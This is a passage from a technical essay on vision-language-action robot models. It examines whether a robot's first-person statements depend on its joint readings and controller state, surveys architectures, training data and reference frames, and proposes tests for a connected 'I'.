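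*Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA* (2026) describes a June 2026 model that still uses this design. It divides its tokens into the same three blocks in the same order as π0, and its action expert also takes in the joint state. The conclusion about π0's joint readings therefore applies to this model too.

### Joint angles in the prompt

*π0.5* (2025) lets proprioceptive readings influence the text the model writes, which π0 had prevented. The system rounds each reading to one of a fixed set of values and writes the result into the prompt as text, next to the instruction. The readings cover the joint angles, the gripper's pose, the height of the torso and the speed of the wheeled base. The images, instruction and readings can all attend to one another, and the text the model then writes can attend to all of them.

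The model works in two stages. Given the order "put away the dishes", it first writes a subtask such as "pick up the plate", and then it produces the movements for that subtask. The report expresses this as a product of two probabilities:

π(*a*, *s* | *o*, ℓ) = π(*a* | *o*, *s*) × π(*s* | *o*, ℓ)

Here ℓ is the order, *s* the subtask text, *a* the action chunk and *o* the observation, which includes the images and the joint readings. Since *o* appears in both factors, the joint readings can affect both the words and the movement. The movement also depends on the words, because the action factor contains *s* in place of ℓ. The action expert cannot affect the words, because no token in the backbone attends to it.

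A connected "I" requires the robot's words to depend on what its body is doing. This influence of words on movement runs in the other direction, so it doesn't establish that connection. If the model writes "pick up the plate" and the arm goes to the plate, the sentence has helped to move the body. But the model could write the same subtask whatever its arm was doing, and the arm would still follow the instruction.

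The two stages also complicate the idea of one shared state. π0.5 uses the same weights for both but runs them separately, and it writes subtasks less often than it produces movements. The first stage receives images from all four of the robot's cameras, while the second receives only those from the forward camera and the two wrist cameras. By the time the arm moves, the joint readings used to write the latest subtask may be out of date. If an experimenter changes the network's estimate of the gripper's position during the second stage, the text can't change because the model has already written it, even if both stages use the same kind of estimate. A fair test of whether they do has to make the same change in both runs.

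Later models in the series kept the readings in the backbone but changed their form. According to *π0.7* (2026), π0.6 still used text tokens for them, while π0.7 converts each set of readings directly into a single token and adds tokens for past readings. Text tokens in π0.7 can attend only to tokens that come before them, so whether a word can draw on the elbow angle depends on where the readings appear in the sequence. The third step of the check therefore requires knowing that position as well as whether the backbone receives proprioception.

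### What an open path leaves undecided

If the path from a signal to the robot's words is closed, the signal cannot affect them, because a weight of zero stays at zero whatever the network has learned. An open path shows only that the signal could affect the words. The trained network may still ignore the joint readings when it writes, or use them only to choose between subtasks. For example, π0.5 could write "pick up the plate" correctly from the pictures alone, in which case nothing in its training would make the words depend on the elbow's joint reading.

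A simple experiment would show whether the elbow reading affects the robot's words. It would change only that reading, keep the images and the rest of the prompt fixed, and measure how likely the model is to continue with "my arm is bent" or "my arm is straight". In a model with π0's mask, neither probability can change. In a model like π0.5, they could change, and if "my arm is bent" became more likely when the reading indicated a bent elbow, that would show that the words depend on the reading.

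Even this wouldn't show that the "I" is connected. π0.5 receives its joint readings as ordinary text, and a language model with no body could also learn that a high number in a certain position means a bent elbow, then report the bend as an onlooker reading a printout would. To rule that out, an experimenter has to change the internal state that the controller uses to move the arm while keeping the number in the text the same.

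### What stopped gradients do and don't separate

In its second phase of training, π0.5 learns text and continuous movement together, from a sum of two errors:

total error = text error + α × movement error

The text error also covers the movements, which are compressed into tokens with a scheme called FAST. For the first 280,000 training steps, the developers set α to 0, so the model learned movements only as tokens. They then added the action expert and trained for another 80,000 steps with α at 10.

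Training a network to reduce the sum of its text and movement errors doesn't guarantee that its words and movements will draw on a shared internal state. The network could reduce the text error by using the images and the movement error by using the joint readings, with the two sharing little beyond early image processing. Joint training lets the network learn a connection between them, but favors one only if the state that guides the arm makes the words easier to predict.

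Many developers also limit which weights the movement error can change. A new action expert starts with random weights, and *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) argues that its early gradients can disturb a backbone that already works. Stopping those gradients before they reach the backbone lets the expert learn from the backbone's states without altering them. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of VLA design and training, adds that an untrained expert can otherwise damage the backbone's semantic knowledge, which includes the language ability a robot would need to talk about itself.

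*Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* describes the stopped gradient as sensible only if the backbone also learns to predict movements as part of its language output. *LabVLA* (2026), a model for scientific laboratories, follows this recipe by shielding the backbone from the expert's errors while still training it on FAST tokens and written annotations. Even with this insulation, the layers that produce text have to learn something about how the arm should move. The expert can use what they learn, because a stopped gradient still lets information through when the robot runs.

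If the backbone is instead frozen and never learns to predict movements, the expert has to rely on what the original VLM already represented. Any precise estimate of the hand's position then probably forms inside the expert, where it can't affect the robot's words. *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?* (2026) points out that the insulation study didn't test stopped gradients without FAST tokens. It varies the two separately and finds that the effect of the expert's gradients depends on whether the backbone also learns action tokens. A tester therefore can't infer much from the label "insulated" without knowing what else the backbone learned.

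### Where joint readings help the robot most

Engineers have compared different places to feed proprioception into the model, with the goal of improving control rather than speech. Their results still indicate which designs are likely to spread and whether joint readings affect the part of the network that handles language.

*How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* gives the most detailed comparison. It starts from one π0.5 model, trains versions that differ only in how the joint readings enter, and tests them on 45 short tasks in simulated kitchens, with 50 attempts at each. Without the readings, the robot succeeded in 54.6% of attempts. The rate was 57.7% with the readings as text in the prompt, 56.8% with them as continuous tokens in the backbone, and 55.7% with them next to the action tokens. Two larger designs, which gave the readings their own network or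 let them adjust the action expert's internal signals, both reached 57.6%. Only the gain from text was statistically distinguishable from zero, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 6.1 percentage points.

On 20 longer tasks, the best entry point depended on how much history the model received. With only the current readings, the backbone route reached 34.4% and the action route 28.2%. With the last eight sets of readings, the backbone route stayed about the same, at 33.8%, while the action route rose to 39.0%. When the researchers replaced those eight sets with eight copies of the current one, the action route fell to 30.8%, so most of the gain came from the record of recent movement. They recommend giving the current readings to the backbone and short histories to the action side. A robot built this way could use its joint readings to say that its arm is bent, but not to say that the arm has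 just been moving.

The same researchers tested the effect of joint readings directly by running 180 situations twice with the same images and instruction, once with the readings on and once with them off. When a single set of readings entered through the backbone, switching it off redirected an average of 17.3% of the attention that the language tokens paid to parts of the image, measured over the last six layers. When eight sets entered on the action side, switching them off did not change how the backbone processed language and images, which confirms what a mask like π0's implies. Joint readings can therefore affect language processing when they have a path to it, but the language tokens here were the instruction, and the researchers did not ask the model to describe its arm.

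*Think Proprioceptively* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reported smaller gains. It used the CALVIN benchmark, in which a simulated robot attempts five tasks in a row and the score is the average number completed. The score was 4.44 both without joint readings and with readings sent to the action head. It fell to 4.15 when a newly trained component converted the readings for the backbone, and rose to 4.48 when the readings used tokens from the backbone's existing vocabulary. The gain of 0.04 is too small to establish that the vocabulary matters.

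ThinkProprio, the model that Wang and colleagues built on this result, has a route for joint readings that an attention mask would not reveal. Before the backbone runs, the instruction and the joint readings each select patches of the camera image, and the model discards the rest, keeping about 12 of 100 patches on CALVIN. The instruction tends to select the objects it mentions, and the joint readings tend to select the gripper and whatever it is touching. Even if the mask hid the joint readings from every other token, they would still affect which parts of the image the backbone receives. Testers should therefore include any input filtering in their diagram, as well as the attention between tokens.

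Wu and colleagues found a larger advantage for the backbone on a harder version of LIBERO that changes the camera position, lighting and other conditions. The success rate was 80.5% without proprioception, 87.7% with joint readings in the backbone, 83.4% with the robot's past actions in the policy module, and 84.8% with both. Because the backbone and the policy module received different signals, the difference between 87.7% and 83.4% could come from the kind of signal, the entry point or both. Most of the backbone's gain came from trials with a moved camera, where success rose from 64.9% to 87.2%. On reworded instructions, success fell from 91.8% to 86.2%.

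The three studies do not establish whether projecting joint readings into the backbone generally improves control. Control got worse in one study, improved a little in another and improved considerably in the third, but the models and tasks differed. None of the studies measured first-person sentences. They give engineers practical reasons to let current joint readings reach the backbone, so the path that a connected "I" would need may become common even though nobody builds it for that purpose.

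### Which system says "I"

Most people who talk to a robot will be talking to a different model from the one that moves it. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, uses two models. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a VLA that turns images and language into motor control, and a VLM called Gemini Robotics ER 2 that talks with people, plans the steps and tracks progress. ER 2 is a planner in the sense used here. Google's *Gemini Robotics ER 2 Preview* lists text, images, video and audio as its inputs and text as its output, with no separate input for joint readings.

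ER 2 gets its information about what the robot's body is doing mainly from video. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that it sorted video frames into five stages of a task's completion with 57.4% accuracy. If it says "I have put the cup on the shelf", an onlooker could have reached the same conclusion from the same video. Developers can also let ER 2 call functions they have written, and one of these could return the joint angles as text. That would give ER 2 the angles, but the planner would still have no access to the internal state of the VLA that steers the arm.

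Hansen and Xu also describe tests of ER 2 with three kinds of controller: a VLA on a real robot, a VLA in simulation and a person operating the robot remotely. Given the same video, ER 2, the planner, could say "I'm picking up the cup" whether a VLA or a person was locating the cup and guiding the gripper. Similarly, a site manager watching a crew might say "we're pouring the concrete". The sentence may be true and useful, but it doesn't draw on the manager's sense of where his own hands are.

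If ER 2 sees the cup slip, a single judgement that the grasp has failed could lead it both to say "I dropped it" and to order another attempt. That would be a real link between the planner's words and the robot's behaviour, and a looser definition could count it. On the definition used here, the planner's "I" is still inferred, because the judgement selects the next task without specifying where the fingers are in relation to the cup. The VLA or the person at the controls works that out.

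Kaplan's rule leaves open which of these parts is the speaker, and the choice can change whether a sentence is true. When a person operates the gripper, "I am holding the cup" is true if the speaker is the whole robot but false if the speaker is only the planner, which has no gripper, even though the wiring is the same. Testers should state in advance which components they count as the speaker. Otherwise, two teams could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether what the robot said was true.

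In one experiment, π0.5's developers had GPT-4 write the subtasks while π0.5's controller still moved the arms. The robot did worse on two kitchen tasks than when π0.5 wrote the subtasks. The developers think π0.5 learned to write subtasks that suit its controller by training on similar robot tasks. The result suggests that π0.5's words fit the controller's abilities, but it doesn't show that they depend on where the arm is.

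A robot with a planner on top of its VLA may contain two texts about what it is doing, one from each model. *Vision-Language-Action Models* reports that Gemini Robotics 1.5, the previous version of Google DeepMind's VLA, alternates written reasoning with actions. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) reports that the smaller successor is built on Gemma, a family of language models, so this VLA can inherit Gemma's vocabulary. The VLA might write "I need to move left" while the planner tells a bystander "I'm nearly done". Finding that the VLA's sentence depends on the state that moves the arm would not show whether the planner's sentence does.

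The table gives the result of the check for each design. "Open" means that a dependence is possible, not that anyone has found one.

| Design | Path from joint readings to words | Path from motor commands to words | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Movements as text tokens, no proprioception** (RT-2, OpenVLA) | None, since the model receives no joint readings | Open only for text written after the command | Permits a connection through sight |
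| **Joint state in the action expert, behind a mask** (π0, Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA) | Closed | Closed | Permits a connection through sight if the backbone can still write text; rules out one through the joints |
| **Joint state in the prompt as text** (π0.5) | Open | Closed for the action expert's commands | Permits a connected "I", but equally an inferred one that uses the readings as a printout |
| **Joint state as continuous tokens in the backbone** (π0.7) | Open if the readings come before the text | Depends on whether the text can attend to action tokens | Permits a connected "I" if the mask and token order allow it |
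| **Talking planner above a separate VLA** (Gemini Robotics 2 with ER 2) | None by default; developers can supply readings as text | Only through video or text reports | Permits an inferred "I"; a connected one would need a link to the VLA's internal state |

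## Where the model learned to say "I"

Training determines what the model's words depend on, even when the joint readings can influence them, so the second check is an audit of the training text. For each source, the auditor records whom "I", "you" and "my" refer to, who wrote the words, and what evidence the writer had. The auditor then checks whether any of these words ever referred to the body that the model controls.

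### From countless authors to one assistant

The first and largest source is web text, where "I" stands for whoever wrote the sentence or for a character in it. By Kaplan's rule, it therefore refers to a different person on almost every page. "My arm is bent" may come from a patient's account of a fall, a yoga blog or a novel. A language model learns from such sentences how people talk about their arms, though it has no arm of its own at this stage.

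Developers often train the model further on conversations between a user and an assistant. In the assistant's turns, "I" stands for the assistant and "you" for the user. This is the first source in which "I" stands for something like the model itself, though only as a conversational role without a body. If the model learns to answer "I can't pick things up" as a chatbot, that answer is no longer true when another team later builds a robot from it.

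Not every robot inherits this role. *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* (Lin, Arora and colleagues, 2026) starts from PaliGemma2-PT, a VLM that has not been trained to follow instructions, although a version with that training exists. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) starts from Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, which has had that training. An auditor therefore needs to know the exact version of the backbone as well as its family.

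### Commands with an unspoken "you"

Robot demonstrations come next. A person usually steers the robot by remote control while a computer records the images, joint readings and motor commands, and someone then labels the recording. *Hi Robot* (2025), which puts a talking planner above π0, divides its recordings into skills that mostly last one to three seconds and labels them with phrases such as "pick up one piece of lettuce".

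Such a label contains no pronoun, but an English command has an unspoken subject, "you". The arm that carries out the command in the recording is the kind of arm the model is learning to move, so this unspoken "you" may be the first word in the model's training to stand for the controlled body. To say "I'm picking up the lettuce", the model has to switch from "you" to "I". Assistant conversations contain many examples of this switch, since assistants often answer a user's "can you" with "I can". But the audit should also include the fact that a human operator, not the model, was moving the arm in the recording.

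Some labels follow the movement much more closely. Lin and colleagues wrote a program that compares each gripper's current position with its position 16 steps later, the length of one action chunk, and fills in a template to produce labels such as "Left gripper moves backward down." The program leaves out shifts of less than 2.5 cm along any axis and rotations of less than 20 degrees. These labels come from the same record of the body that the model learns its movements from, so they are good material for learning to connect words with movement. They don't use the first person, and they don't need to, because the left gripper in these recordings always belongs to the robot being trained and the model never has to work out whose it is.

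Robot training can also remove the backbone's ability to say "I". *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* reports that a model trained only on robot actions lost all ability to generate language. On GQA, a test of questions about pictures, the backbone scored 31.68 before robot training and 0.06 after it. The score was 57.69 when ordinary picture-and-text data was added to the training, and 0.00 when only the program's descriptions of gripper movement were added. Before asking such a robot about its arm, testers need to check that it can still answer questions.

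### Replies and plans by another model

If demonstrations contain no first-person speech, developers can use another model to generate some. For Hi Robot, a large VLM received the camera images and the labels of the current and previous skills, then generated a conversation that could have led to the current skill. In one example, the user says "Can you make a sandwich for me? I'm lactose intolerant", and the robot replies "Sure, I won't put cheese on it."

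The "I" in the reply refers to the robot in the recording, and the reply fits what that robot went on to do. But the VLM that wrote it worked as an onlooker would, from images and labels without joint readings. The planner that learns from these replies also receives only images and text. The controller, which moves the arm, never processes the robot's "I", in training or in use. It is a separate copy of the same base model, and its developers trained it on the demonstrations and skill labels without the invented conversations. When the robot runs, a speech program reads the reply aloud, and the system deletes it before sending the command to the controller.

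The invented conversations affect which tasks the robot does. Without them, the planner ignored remarks such as "this is not trash" and included ingredients the user had ruled out. As with ER 2, this influence doesn't connect the planner's "I" to the position of the robot's hand.

An embodied chain of thought is text that a VLA generates about the scene and its plan before it outputs an action. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* presents what it describes as the largest collection of such text, covering 978,743 recordings and about 2,592 hours. A language model, Qwen3.5-397B, generated the goals, plans and reasoning from selected images and the task instruction. The reasoning in the example that the paper prints in full is in the third person: "The robot needs to lower its arm to approach the stove knob for interaction."

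Besides reasoning about "the robot", the same example contains movement phrases such as "move left 4 cm, keep gripper open", which a program calculated from the arm's recorded motion. On VLABench, a set of simulated tasks, a version of the model without either kind of text succeeded in 19.0% of attempts. Adding only the movement phrases raised the rate to 23.1%, and adding only the reasoning lowered it to 18.0%. The movement phrases have no grammatical subject and the reasoning came from an onlooker, so neither provides an example of "I" that depends on the arm.

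### First-person video, third-person words

Robot recordings are expensive, so developers also train on video from cameras that people wear on their heads. Researchers call this video egocentric, or first-person, because it shows the world from the wearer's position, but the accompanying text may contain no first-person words.

For *Ego4D* (2021), a collection with thousands of hours of first-person video, annotators who had not worn the camera described each clip as if to a friend who couldn't see it. They called the wearer "C", as in "#C opens the washing-machine", and used other letters for other people. *Ego-Exo4D* (2023), which adds cameras that film the wearer from outside, also uses "C" for the wearer, as in "C picks up a wrench."

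Even camera wearers who describe their own actions don't always say "I". Participants in *HD-EPIC* (2025) watched their own kitchen videos and recorded spoken descriptions, but the printed examples have no subject, as in "pick plate from a lower shelf using the left hand". *EgoTools* (2026) uses a first-person template that begins "I am using" and then explains the choice of tool. Either the participant or a data collector can write the sentence while watching the video. In both cases, "I" refers to the person using the tool, not to the model that later learns from the sentence.

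*EgoThink* (Cheng, Guo and colleagues, 2023) tests models with first-person questions about 700 images from Ego4D, such as "Am I holding chopsticks in my right hand?" The "I" is the camera wearer, but annotators wrote the questions. GPT-4V, the strongest of the 21 models tested, got the chopsticks question wrong but used the pronouns correctly. It replied that "you" were not holding chopsticks, as an assistant would reply to a user.

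The test measures whether a model correctly interprets a picture from the camera wearer's position. Cheng and colleagues describe it as measuring whether a model can "think" from a first-person perspective, but a model can get full marks by treating the wearer as somebody else, so a high score is not evidence of a connected "I".

Some methods of producing captions exclude what only the camera wearer could know. *PhysBrain* (Lin, Lian et al., 2025) used VLMs to turn human video into three million questions and answers for training robot backbones. To guard against invented details, an automatic check sensibly rejects any answer that mentions a hand the clip doesn't show. The answers therefore include no examples of people reporting where their own hand is when it is hidden behind a box, though people know this without seeing it.

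Adding body sensors would not settle the matter either, because the signals would come from the camera wearer's body. For video that comes with recordings of the wearer's pose, *EgoCaptioner* (2026) converts the measurements into statements about how the wearer moved.

### What the co-training study measured

Lin, Arora and colleagues ran the most thorough test of whether all this text helps a robot act. They trained 89 VLAs on different mixtures of data and ran them 58,000 times in simulation and 2,835 times on real robots. They used the program's descriptions of gripper movement, richer ones written by GPT-5, and 9 million GPT-5 descriptions of human hands in egocentric video.

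The prompts for GPT-5 show how the first person was left out. GPT-5 was prompted to write a "short imperative description" of each image, stating which gripper or hand is moving. For summaries of whole clips of human video, it was also told that it didn't need to mention the agent. The resulting descriptions have nearly the same form for robots and humans. One reads "Left gripper move down onto the gray mug", and another "Left hand reach forward to grasp the rim of the bowl."

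Both kinds of description made the robots better at following instructions, handling new tasks and coping with changes in lighting or background, but neither made a statistically significant difference on familiar tasks in familiar conditions. Descriptions of robot movement helped only in the first phase of training, before the model learned the robot's continuous movements. Descriptions of human video also helped in the second phase, especially with instructions about objects that the robot data didn't include. The researchers attribute this to the variety of objects and settings in the human videos. A model that combined all the useful sources succeeded in 72.6% of attempts at new simulated tasks.

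Text about other people's hands can therefore improve a robot's control even if it contains no first-person words. The study measured task performance and scores on standard picture-and-text tests. It did not compare captions that say "I" with captions that don't, have the robots describe their own bodies, or test whether the words "left gripper" in a robot's answer depend on the state that moves its left gripper.

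### One frame, three captions

Suppose a robot's head camera records a gripper lifting a cup, and three annotators caption the same frame.

Ego4D's captions call the camera wearer "C", as in "C lifts the cup", and use other letters for other people. From many such captions, a model could learn to distinguish the camera wearer from everyone else in view, which is useful for a robot that carries its own camera. But the model would learn this distinction from the viewpoint, and "C" would be a label for whoever is behind the camera.

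The caption "The robot lifts the cup" would be just as correct if a camera across the room had filmed the scene. A model could learn from the caption what a robot lifting something looks like. If two robots were in the room, a reader could not tell from the caption which one had the cup.

"I lift the cup" has the form that a speaking robot needs, yet a model might learn less from its pronoun than from "C". In training, the model's error on a word is

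error = −log₂ *p*(word | images, readings, earlier text)

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the correct word. If every caption in the dataset begins with "I", the model can bring this error to zero by always writing "I", whatever the picture or the joint readings. The rest of the sentence still has to fit the frame, but the pronoun doesn't have to depend on anything.

The pronoun becomes informative only if it varies. Suppose half the frames show the robot's own arm lifting the cup, with the caption "I lift the cup", and half show an identical arm beside it, with the caption "It lifts the cup". A model that can't tell the two cases apart can do no better than give each pronoun a probability of one half, an error of one bit per caption. To remove that error, it has to find a difference between the cases. If the robot's own arm always enters from the bottom of the picture,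 the model can infer "I" from the arm's position. If the arms look alike and change places at random in front of a fixed camera, it has to use the joint readings or motor commands. None of the datasets described here was built to provide this contrast. Even with one that was, the model might still use the readings as a person would use a printout.

### Telling the model which robot it is

The last source is the prompt. A developer might write, "You are a two-armed robot, and the second camera is on your left wrist." The prompt connects "you" with a body, and the model, following the habits of assistant conversation, changes "you" to "I" in its reply. The prompt can be wrong, like the mark on the wrist of Anscombe's "A"-users, so false prompts make a useful test.

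A prompt that assigns a model an identity doesn't always override its pronoun habits from earlier training. For several of their models, Cheng and colleagues used a prompt that begins "You are a person in the situation shown in the image" and asks for answers in the first person. One of these models, LLaVA-7B, still answered the chopsticks question with "Yes, you are holding chopsticks in your right hand." The reply treats the wearer as the user and the model as the assistant. This is a single answer from a 2023 model, so it is weak evidence of how often current models do the same.

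### What labels can't settle

A robot's "I" could be connected to the body it controls even if an audit of the training data finds no example of "I" used for that body. The model may have learned "left gripper move up" from robot labels and the switch from "you" to "I" from conversations. It could then combine them into "I'm moving my left gripper up", a sentence that isn't in its training data. If the part about the gripper draws on the state that moves it, the new sentence could too.

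Even an "I" in every label would not establish a connection, since the wording may make little difference to what a model learns. *Localizing Active Objects from Egocentric Vision with Symbolic World Knowledge* (2023) reports that using a program to turn Ego4D's sentences about "C" into commands had no significant effect on its model's performance. But the model's task was to find objects in pictures, so the result doesn't show whether wording affects how a model talks about itself.

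A direct comparison would train two copies of one backbone on the same robot recordings, with captions that differ only in their subject, "I" for one copy and "Unit 7" for the other. Testers would then ask both copies in conversation what their arms are doing. If both answered with "I" and made the same errors, the pronoun in the captions could not explain how they came to talk about their bodies.

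## How the controller keeps track of where the robot is

In the third check, the tester examines the controller alone to find out what information it has about where things are relative to the robot's body, and which sensors that information comes from. A tester who skips this check may search for a link between words like "I" or "my arm" and a state that the controller doesn't have.

People's eyes move with their bodies, so they see where things are relative to themselves. Many VLAs, however, get their main picture from a fixed camera on a stand, which shows where a cup is relative to the stand. The robot's own arm appears in that picture as one more object. A wrist camera is attached to the robot's body, but it shows the view from only one hand, and that view turns whenever the wrist turns.

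### One cup and four correct answers

A position only makes sense within a frame of reference, which consists of an origin and a set of axes. Suppose the robot's base is the origin, *x* points forward and *y* points to the robot's left. A cup stands at (0.50, 0.20) and the gripper is at (0.50, 0.35), both in metres. From the base, the cup is half a metre ahead and 20 cm to the left of the midline. From the gripper, it is somewhere else:

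cup − gripper = (0.50 − 0.50, 0.20 − 0.35) = (0, −0.15)

The cup is 15 cm to the gripper's right, as long as the gripper's axes point the same way as the base's. If the wrist rotated 180 degrees, the cup would be 15 cm to the gripper's left, even though neither the cup nor the gripper had changed position.

Now suppose a camera stands across the table on the midline, facing the robot. The robot's left is on the right of the picture, so the cup appears in the right half. The gripper appears even further to the right, so the cup is to the left of the gripper in the image.

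A tester asks, "Is the cup on your left or your right?" and the robot answers, "On my left." This correctly locates the cup relative to the robot's base, but it counts as wrong if the tester wrote the answer key by checking which half of the picture the cup was in. The opposite mistake is also possible. A model that only compares the cup with the gripper in the picture will also say "left," and a tester using a key written for the base frame will wrongly conclude that the model used that frame.

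No single placement can separate the four frames, because there are only two possible answers. Three placements are enough:

| Frame the model uses | Cup at *y* = 0.20, gripper at 0.35 | Cup at −0.10, gripper at 0.35 | Cup at 0.20, gripper at −0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Robot's base** | Left | Right | Left |
| **Gripper, with axes parallel to the base's** | Right | Right | Left |
| **Half of the image** | Right | Left | Right |
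| **Cup compared with gripper in the image** | Left | Left | Right |

Every row has a different sequence, and a model that always outputs "left" matches none of them. The camera has to face the robot. If it were behind the robot, left in the image would also be the robot's left, and a model that used only the cup's position in the image could not be distinguished from one that located the cup relative to its body.

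### Fixing the frame before scoring

Benchmarks define left and right differently, and a single benchmark may use two definitions. *BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark* (2026) defines them from the camera's viewpoint for most questions about direction, but relative to the robot as it faces forward for navigation tasks. Comparing a model's scores on the two kinds of question therefore partly means comparing its performance in two reference frames.

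The prompt can state this difference. *MotorMind* (2026), which uses general VLMs to choose a robot's movements, defines "left" in a goal as left in the fixed camera's image and "left" in a movement command as +*y* from the base. The prompt adds that a target on the right of the image does not necessarily call for the action "right". In the example above, which uses the same axes, the cup is to the left of the gripper in the picture, but the gripper has to move right to reach it.

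Another solution is to avoid direction words. In *VoLo* (2026), a system for long manipulation tasks, the front camera reverses both left and right and front and back relative to the robot. Its prompt therefore calls for descriptions such as "the grey container next to the red block" instead of "the right bin". Such descriptions work well for picking out a container but are a poor test of self-location, because they are true from any viewpoint.

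Stating the frame doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. The *Technical Report of RoboSpatial Challenge at CVPR 2026* (2026) describes RoboBrain2.5, a VLM for robots that gives directions from the camera's point of view by default. The team wanted directions from the point of view of objects in the scene, such as a chair, and explained in the prompt how to convert one into the other, but the model did not do so reliably. In one case from *Seeing Across Views* (2025), GPT-5 had to plan a movement in the frame of the robot's left gripper. The correct movement was backward, but it chose forward, which in that frame meant hitting a cup.

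A tester can reduce the risk by writing the answer key from measured coordinates and naming the frame in the question, as in "from your base, facing forward". The tester can also put red tape at one end of the table and blue tape at the other, then ask which one the gripper must move towards to reach the cup. The correct answer is the same in every frame, so if a model still fails, the error is more likely to be about the positions than the meaning of "left".

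### Moving the outside camera

A controller that uses a fixed camera has to get from positions in the camera's frame to movements of the robot. Written out, the conversion is:

*p*(base) = *R* · *p*(camera) + *t*

Here *R* is the rotation between the two sets of axes and *t* is the camera's position relative to the base. Engineers can measure both and program the conversion. VLAs usually receive neither. According to *AnyCamVLA* (2026), they work directly on flat images without information about where the camera is, and tend to overfit to the viewpoints in their training data. The network may have learned to map positions in the image directly to movements, which works only if the camera does not move.

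In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten VLAs on the simulated LIBERO tasks, changing one thing at a time. They moved the outside camera up to twice as far away, swung it around the scene, or tilted it by 2 to 10 degrees, and π0's success rate fell from 94.2% to 15.8%. When they changed only the arm's starting posture, the rate fell to 6.6%. Changes in lighting lowered it by only about 15 percentage points.

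A wrist camera helps a lot when the outside camera moves. OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, still succeeded in 59.7% of attempts with its wrist camera, but a version with only the outside camera dropped to 16.8%. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the outside view, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of attempts. The wrist camera did not help when the robot started in a new posture. OpenVLA-OFT then succeeded in 37.2% of attempts with it and 43.7% without it.

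These results don't show how much the outside camera's picture contributes on its own. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* by masking the wrist camera in both training and testing. They further trained a π0.5 model with one fixed outside camera. It succeeded in 91.1% of attempts with the camera in its original position and 16.8% after the camera was moved. When the move changed the camera's distance, the success rate was 1.1%.

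The joint readings gave the robot accurate information about its posture throughout, but it still failed because reaching requires the positions of the hand and the cup in the same coordinate frame. Wu and colleagues' comparison of designs had found that joint readings helped most when the camera moved, so they may make a controller more robust to a moved camera, but they don't guarantee it.

Huang and colleagues then trained the model on pairs of pictures that showed the same moment from two cameras. The correct movement is identical for both, so they added a penalty for any difference between the two predictions:

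penalty = ‖*v*(moved camera) − *v*(usual camera)‖²

Here *v* is the direction in which the action expert shifts its unfinished action chunk. This penalty raised the success rate with moved cameras to 87.2%, from 79.8% for training on the same pictures without it. Applying the penalty to pairs from different moments reduced success to 25.8%, so the gain came from matching views of the same situation rather than from a general smoothing of the output. On a real robot with cameras in positions absent from the training data, successes rose from 48 to 67 out of 90.

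A controller trained this way comes much closer to self-location than one that depends on a single viewpoint, because its movements follow the cup's position relative to the robot even when the cup's place in the picture changes. It may still have no single internal estimate of that position, since the penalty applies to its movements, and the paper notes that matching actions across views is different from matching internal features. In a version trained on fewer viewpoints, the penalty made performance worse from a camera height outside the training range.

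Newer controllers still have this weakness. The VLA in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) succeeds in only 9.8% of attempts on LIBERO-Plus when the camera moves. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that a model called ABot-M0 reaches 65.67% with moved cameras and 60.77% with new starting postures, against 94.92% with changed lighting. *ΔWAM* (2026) tests a related type of controller, called a world action model, which reaches 96.2% with new starting postures but 60.9% with moved cameras. Coping with an unfamiliar posture and with an unfamiliar viewpoint therefore seem to be separate abilities, and a tester shouldn't infer one from the other.

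CamVLA (*From Fixed to Free Cameras*, 2026) handles the conversion explicitly by tracking the position of the robot's hand relative to the outside camera while a person carries the camera around. This gives a tester a definite quantity to look for in the robot's words, which most VLAs don't provide.

### Joint readings as a place in a memorized movement

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025) found in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* that controllers can use accurate joint readings for something other than locating the robot. They trained π0 to put a pen in a holder on a table 80 cm high. It succeeded in all 30 attempts at that height, but failed every time on tables 72 cm and 90 cm high.

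The researchers then shifted the height reading by the difference in table height, so that the controller received the numbers it would have received at 80 cm. It succeeded in all 30 attempts at both heights, which showed that the accurate readings had caused the earlier failures. In training, each hand height had always matched the same stage of the movement, and the controller had apparently learned to use the reading to tell how far it was through a memorized trajectory.

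Removing the readings from training made the controller rely on its cameras. With two wide-angle cameras on the wrist and one overhead, it succeeded in 30 of 30 attempts on the low table and 29 of 30 on the high one. Across three pick-and-place tasks, the average success rate at new heights rose from 0% to 85%. In familiar conditions, controllers trained without the readings did about as well as those trained with them, including on LIBERO, where the averages were 94.5% and 93.8%.

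Two further comparisons show which cameras gave the controller its information about location. With the overhead camera alone, the success rate at new table heights was 21.7%, and each improvement to the wrist view raised it. With two wide-angle wrist cameras and no overhead camera, the rate reached 100%, both at new heights and with the pen holder moved sideways. On a table 100 cm high, adding the overhead view reduced the success rate from 100% to zero. The wrist cameras move with the hand, so a pen directly below the gripper looks much the same at any table height, whereas the overhead picture changes with the height.

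The form of the commands mattered just as much. All of these successes used relative hand movements, such as "5 cm down from here". When the network had to output target hand positions, target joint angles or changes in joint angles, it never succeeded at a new height or with a moved holder. Changes in joint angles fail because their effect on the hand depends on the arm's current posture, which a controller without readings doesn't receive.

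A reading can affect how the arm moves even if the controller doesn't use it to work out where the arm is in relation to anything else. In a test of "I", a robot's words and movements might therefore both change with the height reading only because the reading indicates how far the robot has got through its task.

### Acting as if the cup were in the gripper

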